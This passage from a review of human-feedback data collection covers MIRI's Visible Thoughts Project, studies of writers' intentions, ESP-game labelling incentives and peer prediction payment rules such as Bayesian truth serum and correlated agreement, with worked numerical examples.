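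These averages can't be turned into a rate of misreading, because the two groups were describing different comments. Too few people responded for Chang and colleagues to obtain both halves of the same conversation. If half of all writers meant to share a fact, and readers saw facts only in the other half's comments, the averages would match even though every comment had been misread.

A reader's rating can differ from the writer's by at most 4 points, so if the average ratings differ by 0.4, readers must have misjudged at least 10% of comments. This assumes that the two groups of comments were alike and that both groups of people used the scale in the same way. The true rate could be far higher, because misreadings in opposite directions cancel out.

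To compare what writers intended with how others read their comments, the researchers had outsiders label comments whose writers had stated their intentions. Conversations were more likely to turn uncivil later when a writer meant to share a fact but the comment came across as an opinion. This is a correlation, and some topics may lead to both confusion and rudeness. Still, it suggests that writers' and outsiders' labels carry different information and that both are useful.

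The same split appears in wording, where phrases such as "in fact" were a sign that the writer intended to state a fact, but not that readers would take the comment as one. A classifier trained on outsiders' labels therefore learns how comments come across. That suits a tool that warns people how their post will sound, but not an assistant that has to identify what its user wants.

Chang and colleagues treat the author as the only person who knows the intention with certainty. This slightly overstates the author's reliability, given the implausible answers in the German search survey. The Facebook respondents were also recalling their intentions, many from several weeks earlier. The length of the delay made almost no difference to their answers, which suggests that forgetting had little effect, but this wouldn't reveal a motive that someone had immediately made to look better.

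### The Visible Thoughts Project

One way to keep people from tidying up their motives is to record their reasoning while they are still acting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, offered the largest sum for such records. In November 2021, it announced $1.2 million in prizes and budgets for interactive stories annotated with the thinking behind each step. MIRI hoped a language model trained on these stories would write intelligible thoughts before each piece of story, so people could watch its planning and change the story by editing the thoughts.

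The format came from tabletop role-playing games. A "dungeon master" describes a situation, a player types a short action, and the dungeon master narrates the result. Authors also had to write down the dungeon master's thoughts, including reasoning about the fictional world and about the storytelling. In one example from MIRI's guidelines, a centaur asks the hero for his name and the player doesn't give the real one. The dungeon master recalls that the hero is called Jack and concludes that the player is hiding the name rather than that the player has forgotten it.

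A complete story, or "run", was to have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, which MIRI estimated would take a skilled author two months. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for a further hundred. MIRI could pay promising applicants' expenses in advance and deduct them from any prize. It also wanted to find someone who could manage a large pool of writers, because it considered a shortage of such people a major obstacle to its work.

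MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, or people he appointed, judged the quality of each run and had sole discretion over whether to accept it. Applicants for support had to explain the task in their own words and write two good examples, one borderline example and one bad one. Later, MIRI paid applicants $100 for a sample of six to eight steps, then $50 for five more steps with detailed feedback from a reviewer. Those who passed received a contract at $10 a step.

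These checks could establish that the thoughts were clear, relevant and sufficient to explain the next part of the story, but not that the author had actually thought them. Commenters on the announcement raised this problem, and one suggested having one person write the thoughts and another write the next step, with no other communication between them. MIRI's sample was written in a similar way, with the writers taking turns so that the same person never wrote both a thought and the prompt that followed it. One of the writers reported that this immediately showed when a thought had left too much out.

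Splitting the work between two writers tests whether a thought is enough to guide the next step, which is useful for training a model. It reveals less about what the first writer was thinking, because the second writer has to follow the notes whether or not they are sincere. Another commenter proposed a better test, in which a second team invents replacements for the thoughts in a finished run and is rewarded if judges mistake them for the originals. If judges couldn't tell the difference, the expensive annotations might be no more informative than explanations written afterwards.

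Some evidence suggests that the writers weren't just inventing explanations. One who tried annotating finished text found it much harder than recording thoughts first and then writing the prompt that resulted. But one person may have written both the player's part and the dungeon master's. If so, that person was acting out the dungeon master's uncertainty about what the player meant.

A researcher also raised practical objections. A run would be about 600 pages long, but language models of the time could process only around 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once. Many short stories would provide more variety, and less work would be lost if an author quit. MIRI's side replied that long stories were easier to write per step, that the dataset was also meant for future systems, and that MIRI would gladly pay proportionally for shorter runs if authors could make them coherent.

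Another complaint was low pay. A commenter compared the million-dollar prize, which came to about 3.3 cents a word, with the 6 to 10 cents that most publications pay for fiction that might also advance a writer's career. The first ten runs paid twice as much per word, but in March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes for new runs and offered $10 a step instead, which again came to about 3.3 cents a word at the planned length.

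The first submission to meet the standard had 266 steps and earned $5,320. In a forum discussion around 2023, someone involved with MIRI counted two complete runs of 1,000 steps, with more in progress. The original plan had budgeted for 110 runs. MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024.

In its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI says it had hoped for a useful new kind of training data and for someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but "neither hope played out". It adds that the field had moved on in the meantime. Within about two months of the announcement, a commenter had already linked to research in which large language models wrote out intermediate reasoning when given suitable prompts, without a dataset of this kind.

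This is one project, and its low output has too many possible causes to single one out. The task was long, unfamiliar and not especially well paid, and the plan depended on finding a rare kind of manager. The accepted runs show that some people can write down reasoning that satisfies a demanding reviewer, but not whether that reasoning produced the story.

### Other people's goals and smaller stakes

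In *Deal or No Deal?*, a program assigned the players their goals, such as getting hats, so their messages can teach a system how people pursue a known goal, but not which goals people have.

In *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, Armstrong (2020) asked other alignment researchers for records of people making non-trivial decisions in fairly simple settings, to use in work on deducing preferences. The suggestions included chess, online auctions, poker and dating sites. One commenter found games uninteresting for this purpose if the score was a good proxy for what the player valued, and preferred games of aesthetic choice, such as building a house in *The Sims* or designing a character. These games don't assign an aesthetic goal, so the choices give some evidence of the player's own taste. But the researcher then has to infer the goal from behaviour, and a player may build an ugly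 house out of bad taste or as a deliberate joke.

Declared intentions avoid that trade-off because the Diplomacy players chose for themselves when to lie, but the game still influenced their choice. Its rules permit lying, everyone expects some of it, and a betrayed ally loses only territory in the game. By the published counts, 5.3% of the messages that people sent to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with 2.0% of those they sent to each other. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* attributes the difference to a belief that Cicero doesn't hold grudges. If people lie more when they expect no grudge, the rate among opponents who may never meet again is a poor guide to how often they would lie to a colleague.

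The same caution applies to misreading. Chang and colleagues excluded conversations between Facebook friends, and rival players in a war game have good reason to be guarded. People who know each other well may read each other better, but they may also have more reason to hide a goal, including from the researcher who asks them to declare it.

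## Why rewarding agreement can yield empty answers

Players in the ESP Game, Matchin and Picture This scored only when they matched a partner. These are also games in the economic sense, because each player's reward depends on what someone else chooses. Economists can therefore work out which answers score best, and these often differ from the player's own.

Suppose Clara sees two pictures, A and B, and earns 10 cents if she clicks on the same one as her partner. She prefers A but believes that 70% of partners will choose B. If she clicks on A, she matches with probability 0.3 and earns 3 cents on average. If she clicks on B, she earns 7 cents on average. Her own taste doesn't affect either amount, so her answer under this rule reflects her belief about the majority.

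Clara may also dislike giving a false answer. If honesty is worth 5 cents to her, answering A is worth 8 cents and answering B is worth 7. But if the prize rises to a dollar, B is worth 70 cents and A only 35. Higher pay may make her more attentive, but it also gives her a stronger reason to hide her taste.

If everyone who prefers A reasons as Clara does, they all switch, and everyone clicks on B every time even though 30% prefer A. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing alone. Everyone choosing A would also be an equilibrium, as would everyone choosing the picture on the left.

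People do change their answers in this way. Wang (2024), in *Coordination*, summarises a 1994 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden in which 88 people simply picked an answer in each of several categories, while another 90 won money if their partner gave the same answer. The leading answers included these:

| Category | Top answer when people just picked | Top answer when a match earned money |
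|---|---|---|
| Colour | Blue (38.6%) | Red (58.9%) |
| Number | 7 (11.4%) | 1 (40.0%) |
| Year | 1971 (8.0%) | 1990 (61.1%) |
| Boy's name | John (9.1%) | John (50.0%) |
| Flower | Rose (35.2%) | Rose (66.7%) |

Two people picking a name freely would both say "John" less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for two people trying to match. The extra agreement came from thinking about the partner, not from a shared taste in names. For colours, the most common answer also differed between the two groups. The people picking freely weren't asked for their favourites, but the result suggests that a game that rewards agreement can miss the majority's own choice as well as the minority's.

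### Common words first

Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, model how two players label a single image. A set of words fits the image, and some are more common in English than others. Each player decides how much effort to put in and in what order to type the words she thinks of. With low effort, she thinks only of words from the common part of the set, while with high effort she draws on all of it. She knows how common each word is, but not which words her partner has thought of.

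Jain and Parkes assume that players want to match as early as possible and don't care on which word. This fits the original game, which gave the same points for any word and put players under time pressure. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for both players to put in low effort and type their most common words first.

If your partner types common words first, a common word is more likely than a rare one to be on her list, and if it is there, she will reach it sooner. Moving common words up your own list therefore raises the chance of an early match. For the same reason, replacing the rare words on your list with common ones never lowers the chance of a match by any given point, so the effort of thinking of rare words brings no advantage.

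The result is fairly robust. It doesn't depend on how much players value an early match over a late one, or on the exact frequencies of the words, provided that some are more common than others and both players rank them in the same order. It also doesn't depend on effort being unpleasant. Even if rare words came to mind without effort, a player would do better without them, and this is still true when her partner makes a high effort but types common words first.

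The strategy is best only on average. Suppose you have thought of "bird" and "brown", and your partner has thought of "brown" and "woodcock". She types "brown" first. Starting with "brown" would have been better for you too, but you can't see her list, so you start with "bird".

Jain and Parkes then suppose that players care only about matching on the rarest word possible, perhaps because rarer words earn more points and the time limit is generous. Typing common words first is now a mistake. If two players' lists share several words and both type theirs from rarest to most common, they will match on the rarest word they share. When both have made the same effort, neither could do better with a different order, even after seeing the other's list.

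Effort is harder to change. If your partner thinks only of common words, preparing rare ones is a waste, so low effort remains an equilibrium. High effort also becomes an equilibrium if points rise fast enough with a word's rarity. In English, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common, so it is enough to add the same number of points for each step down the ranking. The tenth word is then about a tenth as likely to be on your partner's list but earns ten times as much, so aiming for it earns about as many points on average as aiming for the most common word.

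Such a scheme needs a ranking of all the words that fit an image, which the game is supposed to discover. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and raising them as more words come in. Their model also assumes that every word a player considers fits the image, so we can't use it to predict whether large rewards for rare words would tempt players to agree on rare words that don't fit.

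### A program that never saw the pictures

Google ran its own version of the ESP Game, in which a label earned between 50 and 150 points depending on how specific it was. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, tested how much the players' labels still contributed by writing a program that played without looking at the images. It saw only the taboo words. For each candidate word t, it calculated

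score(t) = P(t) × the product, over all taboo words s, of P(s is already present, given that t comes next)

with the probabilities estimated from earlier labels. Words that are common in general score well, as do words that tend to follow the taboo words on the list. When the taboo words were "car" and "suv", for instance, the program tried "wheels" and "vehicle", then matched its human partner on "truck".

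In 205 test games, the program matched its partner on 69% of 1,335 images, and on 81% of the 1,105 images that had at least one taboo word. It entered about four words per image. The match was usually the second or third word its partner typed, so the program didn't depend on people typing long lists until they reached an odd word.

By subtraction, it matched only about one in ten of the 230 images without taboo words. With no clue to their content, it could only offer the most common labels. The designers had added taboo words to make players find new labels, but those words revealed enough about the image to make the next label predictable.

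The program could predict the labels only because people had already labelled thousands of images. The labels were correct, but many added little information. Of the 496 images labelled "guy", 81% also had the label "man". Colours made up more than 10% of all taboo words. Somebody who recognises an oak gains little by typing "oak", because "tree" and "green" are both more likely to match.

Robertson and colleagues measured the information in each label in bits. A label that the program rated 50% likely carries one bit, and one it rated 25% likely carries two. The first label on an image carried 9.2 bits on average, and the fifth carried 7.5. If all 4,958 words in the data had been equally likely, each label would have carried 12.3 bits.

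Individual players' words followed the opposite pattern. Their first suggestion for an image carried 8.7 bits on average, and their fifth and later suggestions carried 11.7. Players often had more informative words to offer, but an obvious word was likely to end the round before they typed them. Jain and Parkes predict this order, but it doesn't prove that players were being strategic, because common words may simply come to mind first.

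Google's points did little to change the best way to play. When the program chose words to maximise its score instead of its number of matches, its first word was the same 95% of the time. Robertson and colleagues proposed awarding points in proportion to the information each word added, measured in bits, so that "red" would earn little after "sunset" and "sky" but more after "face" and "nose". They also suggested counting obvious words such as "black" only after ten seconds. They left testing these schemes on players to later studies.

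### What both players know that they both know

The ESP Game is one example of output agreement, which *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) analyses in general. Two players answer the same question, and they earn less the further apart their answers are. The question could ask for a word, a rating or a choice between two pictures. The players start with the same beliefs about what is likely. Each then learns something about the item, and each knows what kinds of things the other can notice.

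A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Suppose Clara can recognise a woodcock, but her partner Dev can only tell that it is a bird. When they see a picture of a woodcock, it is common knowledge that the picture shows a bird, but not which kind.

Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which both players give the best answer based on their common knowledge alone. Because both use the same information, they give the same answer and receive the full reward. A player who gives any other answer earns less because her answer is further from her partner's. In this equilibrium, Clara types "bird", and the dataset doesn't capture her knowledge of woodcocks.

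Rewarding agreement can fail to produce the right answer even when both players know it. Waggoner and Chen give a numerical example that fits two annotators checking a chatbot's replies. Suppose 40% of replies are fine, 35% contain a subtle error and 25% contain a glaring one. Clara, an expert, notices every error, but they all look equally obvious to her, so she can't tell which ones Dev would miss. Dev notices only the glaring ones. Each must report "fine" or "faulty", and they earn a reward if they agree.

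Suppose Clara starts out honest. When Dev sees no error, the reply is fine with probability 0.40/0.75, or 53%, so he reports "fine". When he sees a glaring error, he reports "faulty". But when Clara finds an error, Dev has missed it with probability 0.35/0.60, or 58%, so her best report is "fine". She now reports "fine" every time. Dev works this out and reports "fine" even when he sees a glaring error.

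Both annotators now label every reply "fine", although 60% of the replies are faulty and both have seen the error in a quarter of them. Waggoner and Chen show that the result can be arbitrarily bad, with both players reporting an answer that is almost never true.

Numerical ratings work better. If the penalty is the square of the difference between the two ratings, each player does best by reporting the average of what she expects her partner to say. Repeating this reasoning leads both players to report the average based on their common knowledge. In the example, Clara and Dev would both rate every reply as 60% likely to be faulty, which is correct on average but useless for telling replies apart.

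Real annotators probably don't reason that far. If Clara starts from honest ratings of 0 and 1, works out Dev's best response and then her own, she rates fine replies at 0.47 and faulty ones at 0.69. Her ratings still distinguish the two, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.22.

Waggoner and Chen conclude that no rule can guarantee to reward answers more specific than common knowledge unless it assumes something about what players know. They reason from a case in which one player knows a great deal and her partners know nothing. The partners' answers don't vary with the truth, and the system can base rewards only on the answers, so the same report earns the informed player the most whatever the truth is. Peer prediction rules do make assumptions about what players know.

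### Arranging the answer in advance

Two players who agree to type "a" for every image are in an uninformative equilibrium, because their answers don't depend on what the images show. Waggoner and Chen prove that, under very weak conditions, every rule that rewards answers without checking them has an uninformative equilibrium. Designers can still make such an equilibrium hard to reach or unrewarding.

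Random pairing keeps friends apart. Suppose two honest players who are paired give the same answer 60% of the time, and a cheat who always types "a" matches only other cheats. Cheating then earns more per image than honest play only if cheats make up over 37.5% of the players. If they make up 10%, only one pair in a hundred consists of two cheats.

Random pairing gives much less protection when players choose between two pictures. A cheat who always clicks on the left one matches an honest partner half the time by luck, so cheating becomes worthwhile once a sixth of the players do it. Showing the pictures to each partner in a different order, as Picture This did, stops this trick, but cheats could still agree on a rule based on content, such as always choosing the brighter picture. Cheats also save time by not thinking about their answers. Random pairing offers little protection if only a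 few people are online or if cheats post the agreed answer on a forum.

Taboo words prevent players from reusing a fixed answer, because once a pair has matched on "a", the next pair must use something else. But both cheats see the same taboo list, so they could agree to type the next unused letter of the alphabet. Robertson and colleagues suggested showing players only the number of taboo words and giving no points for matching on one, which would also have deprived their program of its clues. Jain and Parkes mention a three-player version in which a "blocker" types words that the other two can't use to match. Neither idea works for a choice between A and B, because banning one answer would leave only the other.

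Planted test questions catch players who ignore the picture. They are less effective against players who look at it and guess the popular answer, because that answer is usually correct for a planted question.

Another defence is to accept a label only after several pairs have produced it. If each pair is right at least half the time and their errors are independent, a label that five pairs have confirmed is wrong at most once in 32 times. But cheats who share a plan don't make independent errors. Neither do honest players who are all guessing the majority's view, and their repeated agreement makes a shared bias look like certainty. Requiring several confirmations also conflicts with taboo words, since a word can't collect five confirmations if the game bans it after the first.

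### Matching a partner or helping one guess

Jain and Parkes cite Ho and Chen (not the Chen who worked with Waggoner), who compare two ways players can check each other. In simultaneous verification, players try to match a partner's answer, as in the ESP Game. In sequential verification, a player guesses what a partner is describing, as in Verbosity.

In the simultaneous version, any answer is an equilibrium if both players give it, so predicting which one they will choose requires a further assumption. Ho and Chen assume that players settle on the answer they have come across most often in connection with the item. This favours words that are common in general as well as words that are relevant. In the sequential version, the describer doesn't need to predict her partner's wording, because she can use any description that makes the right item the most likely guess. For example, she could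 describe an elephant as "a grey animal with a trunk" or "the largest animal on land".

Ho and Chen tried both versions on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 120 words. The matching game produced 1,878 labels, 384 of them distinct, and the guessing game produced 4,368, with 2,634 distinct. For "mathematics", players of the matching game agreed on words such as "add" and "calculus", while the guessing game produced phrases such as "science with numbers". Labels in the guessing game were also longer, averaging 2.6 words against 1.0 in the matching game, and longer labels are bound to be more varied.

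The guessing game accepted 335 misspelt labels, while the matching game accepted none, because a guesser can understand a misspelt clue but two players rarely make the same spelling mistake. Typing "a" every time would fail in a guessing game, since the item keeps changing. But the describer can send her partner messages, so she could reveal the answer by typing it backwards. A guessing game also needs a hidden item for the guesser to name, and there is none when the question is which picture somebody likes.

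### When the common answer is the right one

Sometimes the collector wants the common answer, as in Common Consensus. An image search engine likewise needs the label "dog" before the breed. In such cases, asking players to predict the majority can even help, because each player draws on what they know about many people instead of reporting only their own taste.

Rewarding agreement reveals the majority's preference only if players are right about what the majority prefers. Suppose 60% of people privately prefer A, but nearly everyone believes that B is more popular. Players who want to match others' answers will choose B, so the dataset will record what people believe is popular rather than what most of them prefer.

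Players are more likely to be honest when they have no idea what is popular. Suppose Clara thinks it equally likely that A appeals to 70% of people or to 30%. If she likes A herself, that is evidence for the higher figure, and her estimate of the chance that a partner will choose A rises from 50% to 58%. Choosing A honestly therefore also gives her the best chance of a match. For this reason, rewarding agreement distorts answers least when players judge unfamiliar things, such as two newly generated images, and more when they judge a well-known style or opinion.

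Rewarding agreement harms people with minority preferences the most. If a minority prefers A but all of them click on B to earn points for matching the majority, their preference never enters the data, so collecting more labels won't reveal it.

Pairing players with similar backgrounds would preserve some of the specific answers that random pairing discourages. Two birdwatchers who know they share the hobby can safely type "woodcock", because the word is common knowledge between them. Similarly, two people from a minority could match on an answer that would fail with a random partner. But such pairing weakens the defence against collusion, since people who share an interest are more likely to know each other.

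## Payment rules that work without an answer key

Under output agreement, Clara's own taste in pictures did not affect what she earned. Peer prediction rules make her taste affect her earnings by using the link between what people like and what they expect others to like. Someone who likes A usually expects A to be a little more popular than someone who likes B would expect.

All of these rules follow the same steps. An annotator looks at an item and forms a judgement, which economists call her private signal because nobody else can see it. She then submits a report, which may differ from her judgement. The collector picks a peer, another annotator who reported on the same item or a related one, and uses a formula to turn their reports into a score. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) gives the usual requirement for the formula, which is that reporting her true judgement, whatever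 it is, must earn the annotator more on average than reporting anything else if the peer is honest. Everyone reporting honestly is then an equilibrium, though there may be others.

### Scoring a report as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the original rule in 2005. The collector works out what an honest annotator with each judgement would expect her peer to report, then scores her report as if she had made that forecast. If she reports x and the peer reports y, one version is

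score = log P(peer reports y, given that the annotator's judgement is x)

The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters earn the most on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

Suppose people who prefer A expect 30% of others to prefer it too, while people who prefer B expect only 20% to prefer A. The collector knows both figures and pays 20 cents plus ten times the score:

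| | Partner reports A | Partner reports B |
|---|---|---|
| Clara reports A | 8.0 cents | 16.4 cents |
| Clara reports B | 3.9 cents | 17.8 cents |

Clara prefers A, so she expects her partner to report A 30% of the time. Reporting A earns her 13.9 cents on average, and reporting B earns 13.6. Someone who prefers B earns 15.0 cents on average by reporting B and 14.7 by reporting A. Both now earn more by being honest, even though Clara knows she is in the minority.

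The margin is only about a quarter of a cent, and it exists only if the collector's figures are right. If Clara expects 24% of people to share her taste, she earns more by reporting B. The collector therefore needs to know in advance how people's tastes are distributed and how each taste affects beliefs about the others, which is close to what the collector wanted to learn from the labels.

Annotators can also earn more by coordinating than by being honest. If everyone reports B regardless of taste, everyone earns 17.8 cents, compared with an average of 14.8 for honesty, and nobody gains by changing alone. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) cites a proof that under early peer prediction rules in general, always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad" are both equilibria, and at least one of them pays more than honesty. According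 to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), a later modification makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but the collector still needs full knowledge of what annotators believe before they see the item.

### Asking annotators for the forecast

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets that knowledge from the annotators. Each gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. Let s be the actual share for an answer and f the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for it. An annotator who gives answer k and forecasts a share p for each answer earns

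score = log(s_k / f_k) + α × Σ_j s_j × log(p_j / s_j)

where α is a positive weight. The second part rewards accurate forecasting and is zero at best. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose 30% of a large group choose A and the rest choose B. The people who chose A forecast that 30% of the group will choose it, and the rest forecast 20%. The geometric mean of these forecasts is 22.6%, so A is more common than forecast, and everyone who chose it earns log(0.30/0.226), or 0.28. B is less common than forecast, at 70% against 76.9%, so everyone who chose it earns −0.09.

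Clara expects A to get 30% and the average forecast for A to be between 20% and 30%, so she thinks A is likely to exceed its forecast. Someone who prefers B expects A to get only 20%, so he thinks B is the answer likely to exceed its forecast. Both therefore have a reason to answer honestly, and the collector doesn't need to know either figure.

The annotators must still start from the same beliefs, and Dasgupta and Ghosh explain that the guarantee holds only as the number of reports per item grows without limit. Preference datasets usually have few labels per item. *GameLabel-10K* averaged fewer than two per pair of images. Dasgupta and Ghosh describe a later variant that works for small groups, but it pays the maximum to a group whose members all give the same answer. The collector also has to pay annotators for the effort of forecasting.

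### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh removed the need for forecasts by comparing annotators across several items. Suppose Clara and Dev rate many chatbot replies as good or bad, and their honest judgements fall out like this:

| | Dev judges it good | Dev judges it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Clara judges it good | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Clara judges it bad | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Clara and Dev agree on 70% of replies, but some of that agreement would occur even if they were rating different replies. Each rates 55% of replies good, so Clara's rating of one reply matches Dev's rating of another with probability 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or 50.5%. The rule pays for agreement on the same reply minus agreement across different replies, so honest raters earn 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195 on average.

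If Clara rates everything good without reading, she matches Dev on 55% of shared replies and 55% of unrelated ones, so she earns nothing. If Dev does the same, they match on 100% of both kinds of reply and still earn nothing. Random answers also earn nothing. Annotators in an uninformative equilibrium therefore earn the same as people who don't take part, which was not true under output agreement or the 2005 rule.

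This also fixes the earlier example, in which Clara and Dev ended up labelling every reply "fine". When Clara finds an error, Dev misses it 58% of the time, but he rates 75% of all replies "fine". After finding an error, she now earns 0.58 − 0.75 = −0.17 for reporting "fine" and 0.42 − 0.25 = +0.17 for reporting "faulty". Dev also earns the most by reporting honestly.

The rule makes effort worthwhile only if each point is worth enough money. If Clara values the effort of careful reading at 6 cents per reply, as in the 30-cent example, each point has to be worth more than 6/0.195, or 31 cents. The required value rises steeply when nearly all the replies deserve the same rating. Two annotators who each rate 95% of replies good and agree on 94% of them earn only 0.035 points per reply on average, so a point would have to be worth over $1.70 to make up for the same effort. The rule therefore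 gives annotators little incentive to look for rare faults unless the collector pays a great deal or adds more faulty replies.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This holds even if annotators differ in ability and change strategy from item to item. If each item also has some chance, however small, of being rated by a trustworthy annotator, honesty is essentially the only equilibrium. The collector doesn't have to know who the trustworthy annotators are. The proofs assume that each item has a true answer of "good" or "bad" and that anyone who tries is right at least half the time. These assumptions suit questions such as whether a reply contains an error, but not matters of taste.

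*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. Its rule, correlated agreement, counts two answers as a match if they occur together on the same item more often than they would by chance. On a five-point preference scale, "A much better" and "A slightly better" would probably count as a match, because people who agree that A is better often differ about how much.

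An annotator may then have no reason to distinguish between the two. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that honesty is strictly best when no two answers match exactly the same set of other answers. If two answers do, swapping one for the other does not lower the annotator's pay. Shnayder and colleagues give a weaker but more general guarantee that no equilibrium pays more than honesty and that honesty pays more than any strategy that ignores the items. Losing the distinction may not matter much in practice, since trainers often discard the strength of a preference.

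The collector needs to know which answers tend to occur together. Shnayder and colleagues offer a version that learns this from the reports, but its guarantee is slightly weaker. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) points out that learning the pattern separately for each pair of annotators takes many labels from each person. One proposed remedy is to group similar annotators and learn the pattern for each group.

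### A rule for comparisons

Multi-task rules assume that all items are alike before anyone looks at them. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) observe that comparisons don't fit this assumption because they are linked. If A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C.

Comparisons are usually presented with the two replies in random order, which causes another difficulty. Honest annotators then choose the reply on the left half the time, so the agreement expected across different pairs is always 50%. Subtracting this constant doesn't change which answer pays more, so an annotator with an honest partner has the same incentive as under output agreement. Clara, who likes A but expects 70% of people to choose B, would expect to earn 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 by being honest and 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 by lying.

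Chen and colleagues make use of the links between pairs. Clara compares A with B, Dev compares a third reply C with B, and Ella compares C with A. Write +1 if an annotator prefers the first reply named and −1 if she prefers the second. Clara's score is

score = (Clara's label × Dev's label) − (Clara's label × Ella's label)

Clara gets a bonus if her label matches Dev's and a penalty if it matches Ella's. Working through the cases shows what this rewards:

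| Dev's and Ella's labels together | Clara reports A better | Clara reports B better |
|---|---|---|
| A beats C, C beats B | +2 | −2 |
| B beats C, C beats A | −2 | +2 |
| C beats both, or loses to both | 0 | 0 |

Her score depends on whether her label fits the order that the other two labels imply. If she honestly prefers A, then A is probably good and B probably poor, so Dev is more likely to choose C over B than Ella is to choose C over A. If those probabilities are 60% and 40%, she earns an average of 2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = +0.4 for an honest label and −0.4 for a dishonest one. If all three always choose the first reply named, the bonus and the penalty cancel.

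Under the theorem, honesty is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. The pay is the same if everyone reports the opposite of what they prefer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can avoid this tie unless the collector already knows something about how the true answers are distributed. They also show that their formula is the only one that works whenever one peer is more likely than another to share the annotator's judgement, apart from versions that rescale it or add amounts the annotator can't influence.

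The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority preferring A to C must be larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, so anyone who trains a reward model in the usual way already assumes it. For every pair, the collector must also have other annotators compare each of the two items with the same third item. This increases the number of comparisons at most sixfold, and the extra comparisons can also be used as labels.

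The rule also assumes that annotators regard all the items as equally promising before they compare them, which limits what it can achieve. Under that assumption, plain output agreement would make honesty an equilibrium too, because annotators who have no idea what is popular can take their own preference as a guide to other people's. The new rule improves on output agreement by paying nothing for empty answers and by letting the collector score a pair that only one person has compared. It doesn't help Clara if she knows that her taste is unusual.

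Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing data in which 249 people had each ranked ten kinds of sushi. They computed what each person would have earned, averaging over 100 random sets of comparisons. More than 75% of people had positive scores when all the reports matched people's real rankings, compared with about half when all the reports were random. A person who answered at random while everyone else reported truthfully would usually have earned less than by reporting truthfully.

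These results show that real tastes have enough in common for the formula to work, but they come from an unusually uniform group. To avoid large violations of transitivity, the researchers selected women aged 30 to 49 who had taken more than five minutes over the task and had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan. Further tests on other groups also favoured the rule. Even in the selected group, up to a quarter of the people who ranked the sushi sincerely would have earned nothing or lost points. The only cheating tested in that group was random answering, which is a less demanding test of the rule than guessing what is popular.

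The same formula works with people in place of items. An annotator can be paid for agreeing with a friend and charged for agreeing with a stranger, on the assumption that friends have more similar tastes. In data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, truthful answers about listening to Lady Gaga earned 0.37 on average, while random answers earned almost nothing. Pairing friends makes collusion easier, as does any pairing of similar people.

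Chen and colleagues also assume that annotators care only about payment, not about how much effort the work takes. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model annotators who choose both how hard to work and whether to be truthful, and make the same assumptions about preferences as reward modelling does. They set out three properties that a payment rule should have, concerning uninformative equilibria, truthful reporting and effort, and propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement. They "hope to prove" that it has all three, so it is more a research plan than an established rule.

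### Bonuses with a cut-off

If pay rises in proportion to the score, it is enough that honest answers earn the highest score on average. Many collectors instead give a fixed bonus to everyone above a cut-off, or stop hiring people who fall below one. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that these schemes can make lying worthwhile even when honesty gives the best average score.

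Take Clara and Dev's good-or-bad ratings again, and suppose they rate just two replies. Correlated agreement uses each reply once for the bonus and once for the penalty. Clara's possible scores have these probabilities:

| Score | Clara is honest | Clara always reports "good" |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 24% | 0% |
| 0 | 71.5% | 100% |
| −1 | 4.5% | 0% |

Honest reporting has a higher average score than always reporting "good", 0.195 against 0. But if the collector dismisses anyone with a negative score, Clara is safer reporting "good" every time, and she doesn't have to read the replies. A bonus for scoring +1 would instead favor honesty. With 50 replies instead of two, an honest annotator would rarely score below zero, so the problem is worst for people who have supplied few labels.

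A prize for the highest score can also encourage dishonest answers. The peer truth serum, a payment rule related to output agreement, pays for each match in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. In this example, a match on "good" earns 1/0.55, or 1.8, and a match on "bad" earns 1/0.45, or 2.2. An honest Clara earns 1.39 per reply on average and gets the top score of 2.2 on 30% of replies. If she always reports "bad", her average falls to 1.00, but she gets the top score 45% of the time. Someone who needs the top score to win a prize would therefore always report "bad", despite the lower average.

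Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, stochastically dominant truthfulness. For every possible cut-off score, honesty must give the annotator at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy, assuming that her peer is honest. Honesty is then her best strategy whether she wants to avoid a low score, reach a high one or earn more. They found that no existing rule met this standard without strong assumptions. Output agreement meets it if annotators always think their own answer is the one a peer is most likely to give, but this assumption fails for people with minority tastes.

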